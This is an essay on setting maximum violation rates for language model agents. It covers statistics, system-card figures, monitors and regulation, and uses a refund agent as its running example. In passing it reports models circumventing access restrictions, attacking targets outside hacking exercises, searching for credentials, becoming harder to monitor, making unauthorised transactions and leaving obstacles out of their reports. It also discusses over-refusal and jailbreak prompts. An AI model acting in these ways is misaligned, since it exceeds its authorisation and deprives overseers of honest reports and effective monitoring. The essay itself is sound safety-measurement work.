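# Setting acceptable limits for the behaviour of language model agents

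## What is a tolerance when the output is text or an action?

In engineering, a tolerance is the departure from a design value that a buyer or designer will accept. A drawing might specify an axle 20 mm across, with an acceptable range of 19.9 to 20.2 mm. An inspector with a micrometer can check in seconds whether each axle is within that range.

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes replies and also acts through software tools, such as by looking up an order and then issuing a refund. An agent has no physical dimension to measure, such as a diameter, and the same request can produce a different reply each time, so the organisations that run agents have to limit how often a behaviour occurs. A tolerance for an agent is the highest rate of a defined unacceptable behaviour that an organisation will accept, over stated traffic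 and a stated period.

### What is acceptable and what is usual

Manufacturers use two kinds of limit, and the distinction between them applies almost unchanged to agents. A specification limit marks what the customer or designer can accept, regardless of how the process usually performs. *What are specification limits?*, a help page from the statistics software company Minitab, gives the example of a call centre that must answer within 30 seconds. A control limit marks the range within which a process normally varies, and engineers calculate it from the process's past output.

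A process can stay within its control limits and still produce parts outside its specification limits. NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, describes a process with specification limits of 8 and 20, an average of 16 and a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 2. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* explains that control limits usually sit three standard deviations either side of the average, which here means 10 and 22. A part that measures 21 is therefore within the control limits, but the customer will reject it. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of parts will keep coming out above 20 while the chart shows nothing unusual. NIST scores such a process by dividing the distance from its average to the nearer specification limit by three standard deviations. The score here is 4/6, or 0.67,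 and NIST wants at least 1.

Now suppose the factory improves, so that the average is 14 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The control limits tighten to 12.5 and 15.5. If a worn tool then pushes the average up to 16, the chart shows the shift almost at once, even though practically every part is still well within the range of 8 to 20. The factory should check the tool but doesn't need to recall the parts.

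Whether an agent's behaviour is stable is separate from whether it is acceptable. If an agent promises unauthorised refunds in 2% of sessions every week for a year, its behaviour is stable, but it is unacceptable the whole time if the company can accept only 0.1%. An agent whose rate rises from 0.01% to 0.05% has become five times worse but is still within that limit. Setting a tolerance at last quarter's rate plus a margin is a mistake because it allows the agent to stay about as bad as it was before.

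The analogy needs one adjustment. According to JMP, another statistics package, specification limits in manufacturing apply to individual measurements and control limits apply to summary statistics. For an agent, the written policy serves as the specification limits, the 8 and the 20, because it sorts single outputs into good and bad. The tolerance is a separate limit on how many bad outputs the organisation will accept. The closest equivalent in manufacturing is the acceptable quality limit, the worst average percentage of defective parts that a buyer will tolerate.

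### Making open-ended output countable

Variation in wording is the wrong thing to limit. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly sent the same prompts to two small models. With the randomness setting at zero, the number of distinct answers from gpt-4o-mini was still about 24% of the number of runs. At a more typical setting of 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer. Newer models may behave differently. Most of the differences in wording could be harmless paraphrase, but Nicholson's measures cannot distinguish paraphrase from a change of meaning.

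An organisation can count outcomes. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a written "behavior contract" that lists the acceptable ones. For a refund request, these might include paying within the limit, declining with a reason, and passing the case to a person. The organisation can then group a thousand differently worded replies into a few categories.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, express the same idea numerically. They run a task many times, map each reply to a standard outcome, and calculate the share of replies whose outcomes they have marked as undesirable. In their example, a borrower earns €60,000, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments, which is medium risk under the stated rules. With one wording of the prompt, the model sometimes began with "High risk", went through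 the sums and then corrected itself to medium. Those replies are errors if the first classification counts, but the model is 100% correct on that prompt if the whole reply counts. Either count can be valid, depending on how the reply is used. If a loan officer reads it, the correction probably makes it acceptable, but a program that reads only the first line would classify the borrower as high risk.

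Actions need a counting rule too, even though they look easier to count than text. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay inside the boundaries of an assignment, counts a tool call that crosses a boundary as a violation even if the target returns an error. It does not count private reasoning that leads to no action. The grader must cite the call and the clause it broke. Because this rule counts attempts, a company that counted only completed damage would get a lower rate from the same logs.

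### The parts of a written tolerance

A usable tolerance has eight parts, and if one is missing, two careful people can compute different rates from the same records. The example below uses invented figures for a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Its central rule follows a contract in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026). That contract pairs an assumption (a policy service supplies valid authorisation) with a guarantee (the agent refunds only within the authorised limit).

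| Part | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent issues or promises a refund above the amount that the policy service has authorised for the order. If the service gives no answer, the agent must pass the case to a person, and any refund or promise counts as a violation. A refund call counts even if the payment system rejects it. |
| Severity | Serious. Every confirmed case goes to a manager the same day, whatever the month's rate. |
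| Unit | One customer session, from the first message until the customer leaves or 30 minutes pass in silence. A session with several violations counts once. |
| Traffic | A random sample of all live sessions in which a customer asks about a refund. Testers' prompts do not count. |
| Grader | A script compares each refund call with the authorisation record. A language model judge reads the text for promises and cites the message. Human reviewers settle every flagged session and check a random sample of the rest. A session they cannot settle counts as a violation. |
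| Period | One calendar month. |
| Maximum rate | 0.1% of sessions, or 1 in 1,000. |
| Confidence | 95%. The company claims compliance only if the upper confidence bound on the month's rate is below 0.1%. |

A tolerance should treat severity separately because some lapses are recoverable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) divides rules into hard and soft. With probability at least p, the agent must get through an entire session without breaking a hard rule. With the same minimum probability, it must recover within k turns whenever its compliance with the soft rules drops more than δ below full. For example, an agent that gives an over-generous refund breaks a hard rule, but one that replies curtly breaks a soft rule and may recover by apologising two messages later.

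The alternative is to assign each outcome a loss and add everything up as an expected loss, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino also describe. This is useful for budgeting, but as a tolerance it lets a large enough improvement in tone offset an increase in bad refunds. Song describes the same problem with accuracy scores, in a hypothetical release that raises overall accuracy from 86% to 91% while adding a 4% regression on a compliance rule. Setting a separate tolerance for each behaviour prevents gains in one from offsetting failures in another.

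The line about unsettled sessions can change the rate a good deal. Song counts an indeterminate verdict as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules leaves it out of the denominator and reports it separately. If the agent tends to go wrong in the unsettled sessions, leaving them out makes it look better than it is.

Song requires a 100% pass rate on safety rules across repeated test runs, which is reasonable as a condition for release. But an agent can pass such a test and still have a violation rate well above zero in use. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of attempts will pass ten independent runs about 90% of the time. This is why the table includes a confidence bound. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, passes an agent only when the lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the threshold. For a violation rate, the upper bound must be below the maximum.

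A failure rate measured on prompts that testers chose for their difficulty does not estimate the rate in customer traffic. OpenAI keeps such prompt sets separate from its representative ones.

### Why the unit matters

OpenAI's figures on mental health show how much a rate can depend on the unit used to measure it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), as reported in heise online's *ChatGPT*, estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The rate per user is about seven times the rate per message. These are signs of distress in users, not violations by the model, but the choice of unit can change a violation rate in the same way.

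For agents the gap can be much wider, because a session may contain hundreds of actions. If each action breaks a rule with probability p, independently of the rest, a session of n actions contains at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a violation rate of 0.1% per action and 200 actions per session, this is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. To meet the 0.1% session limit in the table over 200 actions, an agent would need a rate of about 0.0005% per action, or one in 200,000.

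Session length can change with the software around the agent. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures rule-breaking in realistic office work, the median run rose from 22 tool calls to 41 when the software pressed the agent to persist. At a constant violation rate of 0.1% per call, the extra calls alone would raise the rate per session from 2.2% to 4.0%. But longer runs don't seem to explain all of the added rule-breaking, because in half of the 439 pairs of runs where only the agent pressed to persist broke a rule, it did so before receiving any reminder to continue.

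Studies of task success give some reason to doubt the independence assumption. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply the same formula to task success and find that an agent whose steps are each 99% reliable has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. They call this "only a baseline", and cite a result that suggests errors cluster. A GPT-4 coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of 20 subtasks and found that 74.4% of runs passed, whereas multiplying the success rates of the separate subtasks predicted 41.4%. Part of that gap arises because the grading skips some intermediate steps. Both results concern task success, so they are only indirect evidence about violations.

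If violations average 0.1% per action over 200 actions, the share of sessions with at least one violation must lie between 0.1% and 20%, however the violations cluster. The 18% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the maximum. With clustering, fewer sessions would contain a violation, but those sessions would contain more violations on average.

The assumption that the rate stays constant is shakier. The 0.1% probably comes from short sessions, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. If the rate tripled after the hundredth action, the 18% would become 33%. Measuring whole sessions of the length customers actually have would remove the need for this assumption.

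Wrongly assuming that failures are independent is more dangerous when one agent checks another. Bhardwaj and colleagues passed tasks between two copies of the same model, and both failed on 90% of the tasks where either did. Two copies that each fail on 10% of tasks would both fail on 1% if their failures were independent. With 90% overlap, both fail on about 9.5%, so the second copy adds hardly any protection.

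Rates per action are also weak because the agent's own behaviour determines the denominator. An agent that doubles its number of actions by adding harmless lookups halves its violation rate without behaving any better. In *MetaAct* (2026), an agent without constraints often ended its run soon after an error and took 220 actions over 20 episodes, while constrained versions continued for 625. Ten violations would be 4.5% of 220 actions but 1.6% of 625, so *MetaAct* mainly measures the share of episodes with a violation. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), which tests whether agents respect file locks, counts violations both per attempt and per opportunity, treating every file at every turn as an opportunity. Even the opportunities depend partly on the agent's earlier commands.

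For most tolerances the session is the better unit, because it is closest to what a customer experiences. It also suits harms that cannot be detected from any single message, such as self-harm risk, whose signs OpenAI says can be "spread across messages". However, a session with one violation counts the same as a session with forty, so the rate per action is still worth keeping for diagnosis.

### When the check is wrong

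Organisations check tolerances with three main tools. In a sampling audit, reviewers count the violations in a random batch of outputs. A language model judge grades outputs against a written rubric. A control chart plots a rate over time against limits computed from its past values. In practice, people combine these tools by using the judge's scores in audits and control charts, so the judge's mistakes affect both.

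A check's false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items it flags, and its miss rate is the share of violations it lets through. How likely a given flag is to be right depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common violations are in the traffic.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check each tool call against a policy before it runs. On their main test, which had equal numbers of violating and compliant episodes, it flagged 96.84% of violating calls and 5.34% of compliant ones. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 calls were violations, the checker would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 5,335 compliant calls, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. If 10% of calls were violations, about two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

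A company that published the raw share of flagged calls would report a violation rate of 5.4% when the true rate is 0.1%. Statisticians can correct for known judge error, within limits. False alarms also compound over a session, as violations do. If each call has a 5.34% chance of a false alarm and the flags are independent, a 22-call session with no violations would get at least one flag about 70% of the time.

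A chart gives a false alarm when it signals a change in the whole stream of outputs that has not happened, whereas a wrong flag is an error about one item. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes a general scheme in which each interaction yields a score and an alarm sounds when a statistic built from the scores crosses a threshold. The operator sets the threshold according to how often the statistic would cross it during normal running. With the usual three-standard-deviation limits and normally distributed data, chance alone puts 0.27% of points outside the limits, or roughly one a year on a daily chart. These false alarms can occur even when the judge has graded every item correctly. Conversely, a judge that wrongly flags a steady 5% of acceptable replies may not set off the chart, because those wrong flags are already part of its normal average.

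Control charts are used to detect drift, a lasting change in an agent's behaviour. A new model version, an edited prompt, a different tool or a new mix of users can cause it. Some researchers use the word more loosely. Nicholson applies it to differences between repeated runs of one prompt, which would be ordinary variation on a control chart. Bhardwaj and colleagues compute a drift score that by default gives 60% of the weight to lost compliance and 40% to how far the agent's recent mix of actions has moved from a baseline. An agent can therefore score as drifting without having broken a rule.

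## What limits do labs, companies and regulators set?

Someone has to choose the maximum rate for every tolerance, and the 0.1% for the refund agent was only an example. OpenAI estimates how often its new models will break its content policies, but it mostly compares the results with the previous model's rather than with a published limit. Companies that run agents can adapt pass marks and error budgets from software engineering. The main EU and US rules require companies to write their own criteria, disclose error rates or report serious incidents by a deadline, but they don't limit how often an agent may misbehave.

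### OpenAI's difficult and representative prompts

With each major model, OpenAI publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests. The cards include results on difficult prompts and sometimes on representative ones.

OpenAI introduced the difficult prompts when its models had nearly reached the top score on older tests. The prompts come from real use, and OpenAI chose them because its existing models did not yet handle them well. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

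For the representative prompts, OpenAI samples past conversations, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. An automated grader then labels the new replies. To test GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, OpenAI used conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2 Thinking. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects users to see fewer violations because other safeguards block some of them.

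OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check whether behaviour has become worse since the last version. If behaviour in the most safety-relevant categories had worsened more, OpenAI would have investigated further and assessed the model more cautiously. It does not say how much worsening it would accept.

One test in the same card measures whether the model treats users with typically male and female names differently. OpenAI uses more than 600 prompts that it considers ten times harder than normal traffic, then divides the result by ten to estimate the everyday rate. This estimate is right only if the ratio between failure rates on hard and ordinary prompts stays the same for each new model, which needs to be checked.

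By July, OpenAI had developed the representative test further. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulated violation rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship, and the older GPT-5.5 using Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a gap at least this large would be if the two models were equally prone to violations. OpenAI treated a gap as significant if that probability was below 10%. The only significant changes were a rise in violations of the sexual-content policy from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in bad responses about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories at once, so chance alone could produce about one significant result for every ten categories.

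OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite the 40% rise in sexual-content violations. It reasoned that the absolute rate was still low and that the model "meets our safety bar" in this area, but it did not give the bar as a number. OpenAI therefore seems to have used two limits, comparing the model with GPT-5.5 to identify a change that needed a second look and then using an absolute standard to decide whether that change was acceptable. Because the absolute standard is unpublished, readers cannot check whether the model met it. The same card reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI again pointed out that the absolute rates were low.

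There is a good reason to prefer comparisons, which is that the measurements themselves keep changing. OpenAI predicted 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the 47 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This looks like a fivefold improvement. But OpenAI had changed its simulation so much by then that it could not even check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.5's real traffic. It also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change from card to card. If OpenAI had set a ceiling of 20 per 100,000 in March, a new grader could have carried a model across it without any change in the model's behaviour. Running the old and new models through the same simulation removes most of this problem. (The simulation has errors of its own, typically a factor of about 1.2 when OpenAI tried it on GPT-5.5.)

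OpenAI's more recent system cards contain less about everyday chat. The model-safety chapter of September's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results on difficult prompts, where Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, but no forecast for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The model-safety chapters of two October publications, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also include results on difficult prompts but no such forecast.

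For Astra, OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding work instead. It took 54,218 tasks that staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue each one from the same point. A monitoring model graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Astra had fewer flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol but more for searching for credentials. Whether Astra is "no worse" than its predecessor therefore depends on whether the standard applies to the total or to every category.

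OpenAI's public summaries also consist mostly of comparisons. Five of the seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra compare the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz's review of that card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

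### Where OpenAI does publish fixed numbers

OpenAI publishes fixed capability thresholds for its models. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, the threshold for "High" capability is 31%, and GPT-6 Sol scored 50.6%. GPT-6 Sol also passed the threshold on one of the other three biology tests and fell just short on another, scoring 79.2% against a threshold of 80%. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability.

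These thresholds differ from a tolerance in two ways. First, they concern what a model could do if asked, and a very capable model may rarely do anything wrong. Second, a company can still release a model that crosses one. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. Even when a threshold is a published number, people make the final decision. An internal safety group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, so missing one threshold by 0.8 points doesn't decide the outcome.

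OpenAI has also announced a behavioural limit without giving its value. GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because its written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. OpenAI promised not to accept further losses in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. About ten weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reports from the model's card that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Outsiders can't tell whether the new model is well inside the limit or close to it, so they can't hold OpenAI to its promise.

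All of this describes one lab, and others may do things differently.

### Limits inside a company

A company that buys a model and builds an agent on it has to set its own limits. Before release, it can require a pass mark, such as the 100% that Song demands on safety rules. After release, the closest thing to a tolerance in ordinary software is the error budget, which Google's reliability engineers popularised. If a web service promises to answer 99.9% of requests correctly, its error budget is the remaining 0.1%. The team can release new features until the budget runs out, then it stops releasing them and works on reliability.

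This carries over to agents fairly well. Suppose the refund agent handles 50,000 sessions a month. At 0.1%, its budget is 50 sessions with a violation. If it has used 30 of them by day 10, it will run out around day 17 at that rate. The company could then stop changing the agent's prompt and tools, except to fix the problem.

Alert thresholds need more adjustment. Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) suggests waking an engineer if a service uses 2% of its 30-day budget in one hour, which is 14.4 times the sustainable pace. A web service with ten million requests a month has a budget of 10,000 failures at the same 0.1%, so 2% is 200 failures, a clear sign of trouble. For the refund agent, 2% is a single session, so the same rule would wake someone for every violation. That may be right for serious violations, but for minor ones the company would need to count violations over days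 or weeks rather than an hour.

Policy violations are also harder to count than failed web requests. Software can log every failed request automatically, but a human or automated reviewer has to judge whether a conversation broke a policy. If human reviewers see 5% of the refund sessions, they will find only two or three of the 50 violations on average. The company therefore has to estimate how much of its budget it has used, and early in the month that estimate will be rough.

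A company can also limit what an agent may do without asking. OpenAI lets developers write a confirmation policy listing the actions that need the user's approval. In OpenAI's tests, which simulated office work with deliberately ambiguous instructions, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The ambiguity makes these rates a poor guide to everyday use, but the policy helped the more error-prone model far more. Both models still made some unauthorised transactions, so an agent can ignore a written instruction. A refund cap that the payment system enforces is more dependable because it applies whatever the model does.

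### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring a tolerance. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, for developers of the most capable models, requires signatories to define tiers of risk in measurable terms, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, they must act, for instance by restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

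However, developers choose the tiers themselves. They base them mainly on capabilities, although they can also consider a model's tendencies and risk estimates. The code also mainly covers large-scale dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. A shop's refund agent could break the shop's policy every day without posing any of these dangers.

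The code is more exact about deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that moderate content automatically to publish indicators of their tools' accuracy and possible rate of error, but it does not cap that rate. A platform whose filter is wrong 10% of the time can comply by publishing that figure. A single accuracy figure can mislead, because if 1% of posts break the rules, a filter that never flags anything is 99% accurate. A false-alarm rate and a miss rate would be much more informative. The duty concerns moderation of users' posts, so it would not normally cover a shop's own refund agent.

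In the US, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary, and NIST leaves each organisation to choose its own risk tolerance. It recommends that organisations document that tolerance, monitor their systems in use and have a way to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

The firm numbers in state laws on frontier AI are deadlines for reporting incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under both laws, a single incident triggers the deadline, however many sessions the model has handled.

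But few incidents will meet California's definition, which includes an injury caused by loss of control over a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An unauthorised refund would fall far short of this definition, so companies have to set and justify their own numerical limits for everyday behaviour.

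### Four ways to justify a number

OpenAI's main approach is to check that a new model is **no worse than the last version**. This helps in practice because errors in the grader affect both models and partly cancel out. But small increases add up. If OpenAI accepted a 40% rise in sexual-content violations at each of five releases, the rate would go from 0.05% to 0.27%, and each system card would show only a modest change. A company can prevent this by keeping one old version as a permanent reference and retesting it with the current grader each time.

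Comparing a model with the last version has the same weakness as basing a tolerance on last quarter's rate, because the last version may also have been bad. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether an agent respects a warning or access restriction that blocks its way. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is a big improvement, and the situations were mostly low-stakes, but 19% could still be too high. Mowshowitz expects the challenge to grow and the tests to become more misleading over time, and so considers a new model that only matches the old one's score to be losing ground.

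The choice of prompts can also favour the new model. On one set of biology jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI notes that the attackers built these prompts to beat its earlier models. Half came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, so the improvement is probably real, but the size of the gap partly reflects how OpenAI collected the prompts. Comparisons on representative traffic are much less affected by this bias.

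A company can require an agent to do no worse than a human. If trained staff give unauthorised refunds in 0.4% of sessions, an agent that does so in 0.3% seems acceptable, because the company already tolerates a higher rate. But human mistakes are scattered, whereas every copy of an agent shares the same weaknesses. If a customer finds a phrase that tricks the agent and posts it online, thousands of people could use it the same evening. An agent may also handle ten times as many sessions as the staff did, so even the lower rate would produce many more unauthorised refunds.

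A company can address the first point by capping how much the agent can pay out in an hour, and the second by limiting the number of violations as well as the rate. It also needs a reliable human violation rate to compare with the agent's. We can't tell whether the 34 serious flags in OpenAI's coding simulation are good or bad by human standards until someone gives engineers the same tasks and grades them in the same way. I expect most companies have never measured their staff's violation rate nearly as carefully as they measure an agent's.

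**A budget of expected harm.** Here a company works backwards from the loss it can accept. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a theoretical proposal for regulating AI risk, defines risk as an expected loss, R = Σ L(ω)p(ω), where L(ω) is the harm of outcome ω and p(ω) is its probability. The system is acceptable if R is no greater than a budget B. Suppose an unauthorised refund costs the shop €40 on average and it can accept losing €2,000 a month. It can then accept 50 violations a month, which is 0.1% of 50,000 sessions. Of the four approaches, only this one derives a maximum rate from something the company cares about.

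It works well when a harm has a price, but there is no agreed price for encouraging someone to hurt themselves. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that each field would still have to specify its harms and acceptable budgets. Rare disasters are also easy to miss. A €100,000 loss that happens once in a million sessions costs €0.10 per session on average, more than the €0.04 from ordinary bad refunds. But a shop with 50,000 sessions a month has only about a 5% chance of seeing such a loss in a given month, so its records will usually make the agent look much safer than it is.

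The offsetting problem with expected losses applies here too. Banerjee and Raju give separate budgets to the risks from data, hardware and models, but their criterion compares only the totals, so the risk from a model could exceed its budget if the risk from data were far enough below its own. It is sensible to use a harm budget for losses that a company can price and repair, and to set separate limits for the others.

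**Zero tolerance for severe acts.** Some acts, such as stealing customers' data, seem too serious to have an acceptable rate. But a perfect test result, like Song's 100% pass rate, cannot show that the true rate is zero. None of Astra's 54,218 simulated coding tasks received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for acts that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor would have caught every such act, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also cautions that a test without failures does not prove that the model will respect every boundary elsewhere.

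The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into someone else's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often reasoned that the setting might be simulated, so it might behave better in a real one. Still, a literal zero-tolerance rule would have required blocking the release based on these results.

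Zero tolerance makes more sense as a rule about how to respond than as a claim that the act never happens. The company commits to stopping and investigating every time the act occurs. Where it can, it also makes the act impossible, for instance by never giving the agent access to the full customer database.

These approaches work best together. For the refund agent, I'd use the harm budget to set the maximum rate, compare each version with the last to catch regressions that stay below that maximum, and respond to any severe act individually. The human rate mainly helps check that the maximum is not absurdly strict or lenient.

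### What happens when a limit is crossed

A bad enough test result can prompt a lab to act even without a published threshold. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an early variant that rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when OpenAI's separate biology filters were off. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. The updated variant refused every request in that test. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so the public was probably never exposed, but OpenAI still restored a layer of protection before the 17 November release. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also changed the same models' refusal boundaries after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well.

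When a deployed model misbehaves, software has to respond first. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation if it detects a potentially severe problem. In some products, the user can then review what happened and decide whether to resume. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, harm can occur before it intervenes. Inside OpenAI, the most urgent alerts page the security team, and a new model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it.

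A company should write down its response before it sees the numbers. Otherwise it can too easily look at a 40% increase and decide that the rate is still low. For the refund agent, the responses might be as follows.

| Limit crossed | Response |
|---|---|
| The new version is significantly worse than the last on the same sessions | Hold the release and find the cause. Release it only if the company can explain the increase and the rate is still below the fixed maximum. |
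| The agent is worse than trained staff on one type of case | Send that type of case to staff until the agent improves. |
| The month's harm budget has run out | Lower the largest refund the agent can issue alone, and allow no changes except fixes. |
| Reviewers confirm one severe act | Block that action immediately, search past sessions for other cases, and restore it only after fixing the cause. |
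| The rate moves outside its control limits but stays within the tolerance | Look for what changed. The agent can keep running. |

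## How should limits on refusals and violations be balanced?

An agent that refuses almost every request will rarely break a rule, so a company that limits only violations can end up with an agent that is safe but useless. The company also needs to limit over-refusal, which means declining or blocking requests that the policy allows.

A limit on an agent's refusal rate, the share of all requests it turns down, applies to correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. If a share h of requests is harmful, and the agent refuses a share c of the harmful requests and a share f of the allowed ones, its refusal rate is hc + (1 − h)f.

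Suppose 2% of requests are harmful, and the agent refuses 95% of those and 1% of the rest. Its refusal rate is about 2.9%. Then someone posts a trick for abusing the agent online, and the harmful share rises to 6%. The refusal rate rises to 6.6%, although the agent treats each kind of request as before. A company with a 5% ceiling on refusals would have to make the agent refuse less often just as abuse increased. An agent that refused 2.9% of requests at random would have the same refusal rate as the original agent while helping with 97% of the harmful requests.

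### One limit for each mistake

The company should set separate limits on harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the agent helps with, and over-refusal, the share of allowed requests that it refuses. An increase in harmful requests doesn't by itself change either share, but both can change if harmful requests become harder to recognise or allowed ones look more suspicious.

The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, covers both unnecessary refusals and violations. Anthropic sent its Claude models single prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Some prompts were harmful, and others touched on sensitive subjects but deserved an answer. The API figures below are for the model without a system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The claude.ai figures are for the model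 with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat app.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts: API | claude.ai | Refusals of benign prompts: API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The app's instructions made Fable 5.1 more cautious, which cut its harmful compliance from 5.33% to 0.47% but raised its over-refusal from zero to 0.34%. But a model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce both errors, and on claude.ai Fable 5.1 made fewer of both than Sonnet 5. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, though its safety overview gives no rates for either improvement.

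The figures for harmful compliance depend on how strict the grader is. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately grades conservatively and often counts such procedural detail as a failure, even in replies that discourage drug use. A charity that works with drug users might count some of those replies as good, and its figures for the same model would then be much lower.

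Anthropic also ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The 0.34% over-refusal rate is therefore for the model in the chat app without those safeguards, whereas customers' complaints about Fable were mostly about the safeguards.

### When blocking is worth it

Nobody can be certain that a request is harmful before answering it, so the company has to choose how much suspicion justifies a block. If it can put a cost on each mistake, the choice is simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_f the cost of a false alarm (blocking an allowed request) and C_m the cost of a miss (allowing a harmful one). Blocking is a mistake only if the request was allowed, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_f. Allowing the request has an expected cost of pC_m. Blocking is cheaper when

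pC_m > (1 − p)C_f.

Adding pC_f to both sides gives p(C_f + C_m) > C_f, so the company should block when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

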